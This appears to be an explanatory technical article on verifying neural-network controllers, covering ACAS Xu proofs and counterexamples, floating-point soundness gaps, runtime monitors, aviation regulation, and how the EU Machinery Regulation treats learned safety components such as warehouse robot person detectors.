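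A proof starts by bounding each neuron over the whole input range. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so the output, a − b, must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds don't settle the question, because they allow negative outputs. The lower bound is too low because it combines a = 0, which happens only at x = 0, with b = 1, which happens only at x = 2.

The tool can then split the range at the point where b starts to rise:

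- For x from 0 to 1, b is 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, b is x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

In both cases y is at least 0, so these two short calculations show that the network does not turn towards the intruder for any of the infinitely many values of x in the range.

Splitting every neuron of an ACAS Xu network in this way could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification tools avoid most of them because tighter bounds often show that a neuron stays in one state throughout the region of interest.

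### What Reluplex proved in 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first proofs of properties for networks as large as those in ACAS Xu. Its tool, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a given property, and proves the property if it can rule out every such input. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. On the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

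The table lists some of the properties they tried.

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proof for all 42 networks tried |
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proof for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Always "strong right" | Proof for the one network tried |
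| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory for a distant intruder, failed for 35 networks. The researchers later accepted this behaviour and concluded that the property was wrong, because the networks are meant to favour repeating the previous advisory. The usefulness of a proof depends on the property being checked, just as the usefulness of Mars Polar Lander's tests depended on its requirements.

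The proofs were also slow. One property of a single network took 50 hours.

### Correct single decisions that end in a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single decision. "Turn if the intruder is directly ahead" can hold even if the turn comes too late or the next advisory reverses it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the drone's heading and so the next inputs. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. A real system faces much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

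The researchers worked backwards from collisions, defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. For each of the five advisories, they calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions where the networks would have given that advisory, then went back another second. If the chain reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the limit of the system's range, they had found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.

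To keep the number of cases finite, the researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps. This left 1,267,200 groups of possible collisions to trace back. They then replayed each suspicious encounter on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to +180°, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input scale.

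Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and took 32 minutes. Another covered a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. They also found that the original networks allowed a collision when the drone flew at 964 feet per second.

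Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions. When their vertical separation was changing, the same number of encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions, so a developer who simulated that many would have had about a 93% chance of seeing none.

The result applies to early prototype networks, not to ACAS Xu products in general. The original table might also lead to a collision in some of these encounters, especially when a slow drone meets a fast intruder. The failure in the tail chase is harder to justify, because the drone would have been safe if it had ignored the advisory.

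Neither study contradicts the other. The networks can turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead, as Katz and colleagues proved, and still collide.

### Proofs about exact numbers and chips that round

Most verification tools analyze a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but a processor keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the processor calculates from left to right, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. If it does the subtraction first, or uses the 64-bit format, the result is 1. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores.

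Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can make a proved property fail when the network runs. They used image classifiers for which a verification tool had reported that no small change to certain pictures would alter the answer. They adjusted each picture's brightness until this was only just true, then searched for a tiny change that made the running network give a different answer.

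They found one in 82 of 320 cases, which were divided equally among five ways of calculating the same networks. A fast method with larger rounding errors gave a wrong answer in 32 of its 64 cases, and a plain matrix multiplication on a graphics processor did so in 8 of 64.

The researchers looked for the worst pictures they could find and did not test ACAS Xu, so these figures are not an estimate of how often a proof would fail in flight. But a proof is supposed to rule out even the worst input. ACAS Xu could have the same problem, since its two best advisories often have similar scores.

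Reluplex also rounds its own calculations to save time, which is a further weakness. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and restored the original equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct proof.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that the problem persists in newer tools. Every tool they tested could approve a network that behaves differently on real hardware. They expect reliable proofs to depend on strong assumptions about the hardware, such as a fixed and known order of calculation. Such assumptions are hard to meet in a data centre but fairly realistic in an aircraft, where the processor and the program stay the same for years.

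A developer can also leave a margin. Suppose a proof shows that the right advisory beats every other by at least a certain score throughout a region. One score may come out too high and the other too low, so the advisory is safe from rounding if:

proven margin > 2 × largest error of a score on the real processor

With a margin of 0.010 and errors of up to 0.002, the advisory can't change, because the two errors add up to at most 0.004. If the developer switches to a coarser number format with errors of up to 0.008, they can add up to 0.016, and the proof no longer covers the aircraft. The developer has to find the largest possible error by analyzing the arithmetic, because measuring a few thousand inputs could miss it.

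### What to test on the target processor

DO-178C already calls for some tests on the target processor, the one that will fly, because certain errors don't appear on a developer's workstation. With a network, the aircraft can differ in at least four places from the model used in the proof.

| Possible difference | What could go wrong | Test on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled model | The conversion software merges layers or reorders additions, and two close scores swap places | Compare the scores with the reference, especially where the advisory is about to change |
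| Number format | Two different scores round to the same value, and the program picks the first | Repeat the comparison in the final format |
| Timing | The advisory comes late when there are many intruders | Measure the slowest response with the most intruders the system allows, at the highest temperature |
| Sensor interface | The sensor sends degrees, but the network expects radians | Feed signals into the sensor connector and record what reaches the network |

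Timing is important because two aircraft flying at 1,200 feet per second can approach each other at 2,400 feet per second. At that speed, they cover the system's whole range in about 25 seconds. Each second of delay brings them 2,400 feet closer, almost five times the 500-foot threshold between a near miss and a near collision.

An error in the sensor interface is a particular problem because the proof remains true. The network gives the right advisory for every angle between −3.14 and 3.14 radians, but the interface sends the angle in degrees, so the network receives 90, which is outside the range the proof covers.

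If the system rounds its inputs, as in Bak and Tran's version, a test on the target can cover all of them. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°, each network has about 1.5 billion possible inputs, and all 45 have about 66 billion. A processor that evaluates 75,000 inputs per second would need about ten days to test them all. This physical test would cover every decision the software can make, because it runs the final program in its final number format on every input it can receive. It would check each decision only in isolation, so the developer would also need to check whole encounters.

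For those, the developer can use a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the real box to simulated aircraft. Random encounters rarely end in a collision, so it makes sense to start with encounters found by a backward search.

These results apply to other boxes with the same processor, compiled program and settings. After an update to the conversion software, the developer has to repeat the score comparison even if the weights are the same.

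### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Neural network verification tools are now regularly tested on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. The organisers defined common file formats for networks and properties, so a developer can check one network with several tools. This reduces the risk that a defect in one tool produces a false proof, but tools that all assume exact arithmetic can be wrong in the same way.

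Whole encounters remain harder to verify. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the ACAS Xu networks avoid collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran later found counterexamples for the prototype, so no such proof was possible for it.

Some researchers are returning to the lookup table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing it as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions that can reproduce the table's choices exactly. If the diagram fits on the aircraft and runs fast enough, using it may be the best option, because there would be no network weights to verify.

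### What aviation authorities require and propose

As of early October 2026, neither European nor US aviation authorities have a binding rule specifically for learned components in aircraft. The most advanced proposal is NPA 2025-07, which the European regulator, EASA, published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA (2026), it responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

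EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that works with them and can act under their oversight (Level 2), and AI that acts with little or no human intervention (Level 3). ACAS Xu could fall under any of the three, depending on whether a remote pilot carries out its advisories, supervises automatic turns or isn't involved at all. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover the same weights if no pilot were involved.

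In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for the earthquake dampers. The extension is also still a draft.

EASA expects evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operating domain. This evidence includes robustness tests, control of the data and of each configuration, and monitoring in service. EASA states that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process, so a DO-160 report and full code coverage would not be enough.

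Industry is writing the technical standard through a joint committee that EUROCAE and SAE International, a US engineering body, formed in 2019. The committee first produced a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, of why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. The new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at a meeting of the US regulator, the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report from that month still listed the standard as in development. According to EUROCAE, a supplement on reinforcement learning is not due until June 2027.

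The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. EASA's 2024 guidance, the basis for its proposal, was also written for models that developers freeze before approval. A controller that changes its own weights in flight therefore has no established route to approval. This makes sense, because after a single learning step the proof, the comparison of scores and the ten-day test would all describe the previous version of the network.

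A US applicant with a fixed network has to agree with the FAA on the evidence under the general safety rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### A simple monitor, and the evidence it needs

Because a complete proof is so difficult, many engineers prefer to let a simple conventional program overrule the network. The program might predict the flight paths of both aircraft and take over if the two would come too close. It could be a few hundred lines long with written requirements, so DO-178C would suit it well. Evidence about the program would still hold after the network was retrained, as it would for the program that limits a learned elevator controller.

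*Safety Nets* combine this idea with formal proof. The developers divide the possible inputs into boxes, and a verification tool checks for each box whether the network can give an advisory that the table would not. Where the check fails, the aircraft uses a stored extract of the table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the extracts in an earlier study took up at most 162 kB. The networks in that study needed 122 to 218 MB, far less than the table's 2 GB but more than the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues thought older units could hold. This method guarantees only agreement with the table, so any dangerous advisory in the table would remain.

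The main objection to a monitor is that it needs evidence of its own. Suppose it takes over eight seconds before a predicted head-on collision and orders a strong turn. An aircraft turning at 3° per second moves sideways by:

sideways distance = (speed / 0.0524) × (1 − cos(3° × seconds))

At 800 feet per second, the drone needs about 5 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, so the monitor acts in time. At 100 feet per second, it needs about 14 seconds, so the monitor acts 6 seconds too late. A developer who tested the monitor only with fast drones would not notice the error. Following DO-178C might not reveal it either, because the program would correctly meet its eight-second requirement.

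The monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. Suppose the network gives a dangerous advisory in one encounter in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of these. Suppose the monitor also intervenes needlessly in one encounter in 1,000, and one in 100 of these interventions creates a danger.

| Source of danger | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Network's advisory | 100 per million encounters | 1 per million |
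| Needless intervention | None | 10 per million |
| Total | 100 per million | 11 per million |

In this example, the monitor makes the aircraft about nine times safer, but its needless interventions now cause most of the remaining danger. The developer should work on reducing them, because improving the network further would hardly help.

The estimate of one miss in 100 also assumes that the monitor and the network fail independently. If both use the same radar and it reports the intruder a mile from its true position, both will probably be wrong. Separate sensors would help, but they would add weight and another box to qualify.

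Despite the objection, a monitor is usually a better use of effort, because engineers can state what it should do and check every part of it. They have to test it together with the network on the target processor, at all speeds the drone can fly, and include encounters in which the monitor should not intervene.

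## Learned safety functions in European machinery: type examination and who is exempt

European machinery law will have a binding rule for learned components from 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) replaces a 2006 directive. Aviation authorities still have no such rule. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes the regulation's coverage of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as a central feature.

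Suppose a robot carries boxes through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, and the robot brakes if a neural network detects a person in any of them. The manufacturer froze the network's weights before selling the robot.

The regulation's requirements cover the network's decisions as well as the hardware. Control systems must withstand operating stresses, and errors in their logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A robot that passes every heat test but drives into a crouching worker could therefore still fail to comply. It is less clear whether anyone outside the company has to check the network before the robot goes on sale.

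### When an outsider has to examine the network

Most machinery manufacturers assess their own products, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Some categories of machinery require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Annex I of the regulation lists these categories in two parts.

Products in Part A always need a notified body. They include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and systems of the same kind that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer may assess these itself only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) that cover all the relevant requirements.

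In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justifies outside review on the grounds that self-evolving systems are data-dependent, opaque, autonomous and connected, which may make harm more likely and more severe. If the robot's manufacturer buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, it doesn't need a second assessment just for building the detector into the robot. If it develops the detector itself, the notified body assesses only the detector, not the wheels and frame.

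### Examining one robot or the company that makes it

The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose how the notified body assesses it. One option is type examination, in which the body studies the technical documentation, examines a specimen that represents the planned production, and runs the tests it considers appropriate. If the design passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the manufacturer must make every unit match the approved type.

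Alternatively, the notified body can approve the company's quality system for designing, making and testing its products. It reviews the documentation for one model of each category, audits the company regularly, and may visit unannounced to test products. The regulation also allows a notified body to examine a single unit, which suits one-off machines.

The choice between type examination and an approved quality system matters most for a network that changes often. A type examination covers one version, and the manufacturer needs additional approval for any modification that may affect conformity. A manufacturer with an approved quality system has to report planned changes to the quality system, but it can probably release retrained weights without showing them to the notified body, as long as its procedures stay the same.

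That is reasonable if the procedures include a test that a worse network would fail, because every new version then has to pass it. If they only require engineers to document the update, the approval provides almost no evidence about the new weights.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could mean behaviour that can change after sale, which would exclude the robot's frozen network, or behaviour that came from learning instead of programming, which would include it.

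The narrow reading rests mainly on the regulation's wording. According to the preamble, the rules on outside review should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions, and a frozen network can no longer learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also consider the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen network has none. If every trained network were self-evolving, the words "machine learning" would have been enough. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which fits this argument but doesn't settle the case of a frozen network.

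The legislative history also gives the narrow reading some support. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association, objected to an earlier proposal that covered "software and AI system ensuring safety functions", and called mandatory outside assessment a departure from established practice. The final text is narrower, so the legislators evidently wanted to leave something out, though perhaps only conventional software.

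Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues for the broad reading. It points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters. In its view, these systems evolved during training and the results appear in operation, so most machine-learning components in machinery will probably fall under the stricter rules. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but its argument has merit because two of the preamble's reasons for outside review, dependence on data and opacity, apply as much to a network with fixed parameters as to one that keeps learning.

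The regulation also forbids changes a machine makes to its own settings or rules if they could lead to hazardous situations. A person detector that kept learning freely in service could hardly comply, so few lawful products would fall into the category under the narrow reading.

The narrow reading fits the wording somewhat better, but the broad one is closer to the purpose. The table shows what each reading would mean for the frozen detector.

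| Reading | Detector sold separately | Detector built into the manufacturer's own robot |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Notified body required | Notified body required for the detector |
| Narrow | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements | Probably no notified body |

If the company sells the detector separately, the manufacturer would probably need a notified body under either reading, because a standard written for laser scanners is unlikely to cover the errors of a neural network.

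The built-in detector is the more worrying case. Part A explicitly includes systems that manufacturers build into their own machines, but Part B's entry on detecting people doesn't mention them, and neither list includes mobile robots as such. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could check the same camera and weights itself, without outside review, just because it doesn't sell them separately. It would still have to meet the safety requirements.

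A similar phrase determines whether the robot has to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. After an accident, the data could be the best evidence of what the network decided, so a manufacturer should keep it under either reading of the phrase.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws.

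Only a few parts of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery: the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, an article on real-world testing, and the closing articles, most of which amend other laws or set transition periods. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision, apply only once machinery law has incorporated the AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* describes the practical effect as an exclusion of technical obligations.

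Most of those obligations will return through machinery law. The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months after January 2027, the robot may therefore have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, which contain little about the quality of training data.

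Manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act once these are available. Until machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, a system that meets the AI Act's standards counts as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements.

Whether the new requirements apply to the robot may also depend on the meaning of "self-evolving". These requirements cover only high-risk AI systems, and a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. If a built-in detector needs no notified body under the narrow reading, it might therefore be exempt from both outside review and the 2028 requirements.

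### Heat, vibration and interference

The regulation doesn't prescribe particular physical tests for the robot, but a notified body would probably want to see it work in a hot chamber, on a vibration table and near a strong radio transmitter. As in the nuclear type tests, the results are evidence about the software only if the real network runs during the test.

Heat can lengthen the robot's stopping distance by slowing the network:

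stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds from the moment a person comes into view until it starts to brake, and then slows down by 1.5 metres per second every second:

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 metres

If a hot processor adds 0.1 seconds, the distance grows to 1.35 metres, so the heat test has to include the reaction time.

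Radio interference can corrupt or interrupt the camera's pictures. The regulation requires a protective device to stop the moving parts, or prevent them from starting, if one of the device's components is missing or fails. A robot that stops when the pictures stop would meet this requirement. But a faulty interface might keep delivering the last good picture, and the network would continue to report an empty aisle. A simple program can detect this fault if the camera numbers its pictures. An interference test with the complete robot is strong evidence about whether that program works.

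While the camera is on the vibration table, the laboratory needs to show it realistic scenes with people in them to check for the blur described in the section on earthquake dampers.

### Stopping in front of test bodies

Next, the robot drives towards objects that represent people. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, uses two cylinders. One, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lies across the robot's path, roughly like a person on the floor. The other, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall, stands upright like a leg.

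Cylinders are useful for testing a bumper or a laser scanner, which reacts to any solid object. A network trained to recognise people might ignore a cylinder and still detect every person. If a developer added pictures of cylinders to the training data, the robot would pass the cylinder test, but this would be almost no evidence that it detects people. A trial of this robot therefore needs realistic dummies of different sizes, clothing and postures, or real people behind a barrier.

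If the laboratory runs 300 approaches and the robot stops every time, then by the rule used earlier for failure-free driving, its chance of missing a person is below 1% at 95% confidence. At a 1% chance, a robot that meets people 50 times a day would miss one every two days on average.

These figures also assume that the test approaches resemble those in the warehouse. Five postures, four kinds of clothing, four light levels and three degrees of concealment behind shelves make 240 combinations, so 300 approaches test each one little more than once on average. A single pass shows only that the chance of a miss in that combination is below 95%.

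The distance at which a person first becomes visible also matters. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.15 metres for each picture the network misses. If the network could first detect a standing person from 3 metres away, it could miss 12 pictures in a row before the robot ran out of room to stop. If the person stepped out from behind a shelf 1.3 metres ahead, a single missed picture would be enough for a collision. Trials that always start at 3 metres therefore provide little evidence about people who appear suddenly.

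### People and lighting that the trials left out

Some results hold for people who weren't in the trials, because they do not depend on who is in front of the robot.

| Result | Does it apply to a crouching person in dim light? |
|---|---|
| Braking distance at a given speed, load and floor surface | Yes |
| Robot stops when the camera fails | Yes |
| Time from picture to brake command | Mostly, if the processor is no hotter or busier |
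| Robot stops for standing adults in bright light | Only weakly |
| Robot stops for test cylinders | Almost not at all |
| Network detects crouching people in a separate set of dim pictures | Yes, as far as the pictures resemble the warehouse |

A manufacturer can reduce the gap by limiting where the robot may work. The regulation's requirements apply under the conditions the manufacturer foresees and in "foreseeable abnormal situations". If customers use the robot only in warehouses closed to the public, the manufacturer may be able to justify trials without children. Omitting trials in dim light would be harder to justify, because a power cut that leaves only emergency lighting is easy to foresee.

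### Reviewing the data and the software

A set of recorded pictures can include far more people and lighting conditions than a trial. Suppose the network detects people in 99.5% of 100,000 test pictures but misses 40 of the 200 that show someone crouching. Its miss rate is then 0.5% overall but 20% for crouching people. A reviewer would notice this only if the manufacturer reported the results for each group.

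Picture tests can also make a run of misses seem less likely than it is. If an unusual posture confuses the network, it may miss the same person in every picture until the robot reaches them. A 5% miss rate makes 12 misses in a row almost impossible only if the misses are independent.

For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes. A description doesn't provide the pictures themselves, so a careful notified body would want to choose some of the test pictures or run the network itself.

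National authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something written in a programming language and understandable to humans. A neural network's weights hardly fit that definition, and an authority would learn more by running the network than by reading them.

### Exemption by consequence

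California exempts some equipment from seismic certification because it is light. IEC 60730, the international standard for automatic controls in household appliances, instead classifies software by what could happen if it fails.

| Class | Role of the software | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety does not depend on it | Room thermostat |
| B | It prevents an unsafe state of the appliance | Door lock of a washing machine |
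| C | It prevents special hazards, such as an explosion | Gas burner control |

The standard does not require special measures against faults for Class A software. Class B software needs measures such as regular self-tests of the processor and memory, and Class C software needs stricter ones. Self-tests don't check a network's decisions, so a Class B or C label would not be enough evidence of how a learned detector behaves.

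The consequences of an error are a much better guide than a robot's weight for deciding which software needs scrutiny. Suppose the warehouse robot has a separate laser scanner that stops it in front of any obstacle, and the network only helps it choose a quiet route. An error by the network then delays the robot. If the manufacturer later removes the scanner to save money and relies on the network to detect people, the same error can injure someone. Under a weight limit, the robot would count as no more dangerous than before because it is now slightly lighter, whereas a classification by consequence would put the same network in a stricter class.

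The disadvantage is that consequence is harder to check than a computer's weight. An inspector has to understand the whole machine to confirm that its safety doesn't depend on a certain program, and the manufacturer may have overlooked a way in which it does. For instance, even with the scanner, the route-planning network might drive the robot off a loading dock that the scanner cannot detect.

The omnibus deals with this problem in the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The route planner's label therefore wouldn't exempt it if its failure could send the robot off the dock.

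When the Commission decides which products belong in Annex I, the Machinery Regulation also requires it to weigh the probability of harm, its severity and reversibility, and the number of people it could affect. A category with a serious inherent risk goes into Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain. Both conditions could easily apply to neural networks that detect people, whether or not the networks keep learning. The Commission could therefore end the dispute over "self-evolving" by amending the list to include frozen networks explicitly.

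### What the technical documents on AI add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, from a network that makes decisions within a safety function to one that engineers have completely separated from it.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, engineers can use existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for this. For Class III, they cannot yet identify adequate methods. The robot's detector probably belongs in Class II, because engineers cannot review its weights line by line but can test it on varied pictures, monitor it in service and add a laser scanner.

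The TS 22440 series builds on this report. A technical specification can set requirements, and the series is planned to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Neither the report nor the series is a harmonised European standard, so following them would not by itself create a legal presumption that the robot complies. They can still help a notified body decide which tests are appropriate for a neural network.

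### When new weights need a new assessment

New weights leave the brakes and frame unchanged but can alter which people the robot stops for. A manufacturer that changes the weights after a type examination therefore almost certainly needs additional approval. The notified body has to run only the tests that the change makes necessary. It could keep the braking and vibration-damage results and repeat the detection trials, picture tests and measurement of reaction time.

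A different rule applies to robots that customers already own. A change to such a robot is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changes to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment, but need not repeat tests on unaffected parts of an assembly of machinery.

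Suppose a warehouse owner retrains the network on its own pictures without the manufacturer's involvement, and the robot starts to overlook people in dark clothing. If the robot now needs an additional laser scanner connected to its safety controls, the retraining is a substantial modification. It isn't if detection is only slightly worse and no new device is needed, even though the risk has increased. The owner has to test the retrained network to find out which case applies.

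Updates that the manufacturer planned from the start do not count as substantial modifications, but its original risk assessment should address them. Although the manufacturer can't assess weights that don't exist yet, it can set conditions in advance. For example, each new version might have to detect at least as many people as the old one in every group of test pictures and respond at least as quickly.

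The robot must also be able to identify its installed safety software at any time, and a log of uploaded versions must remain available for five years after each upload. If the manufacturer gives every set of weights its own version number, an inspector in the warehouse can check whether the robot still runs the network that the notified body examined.
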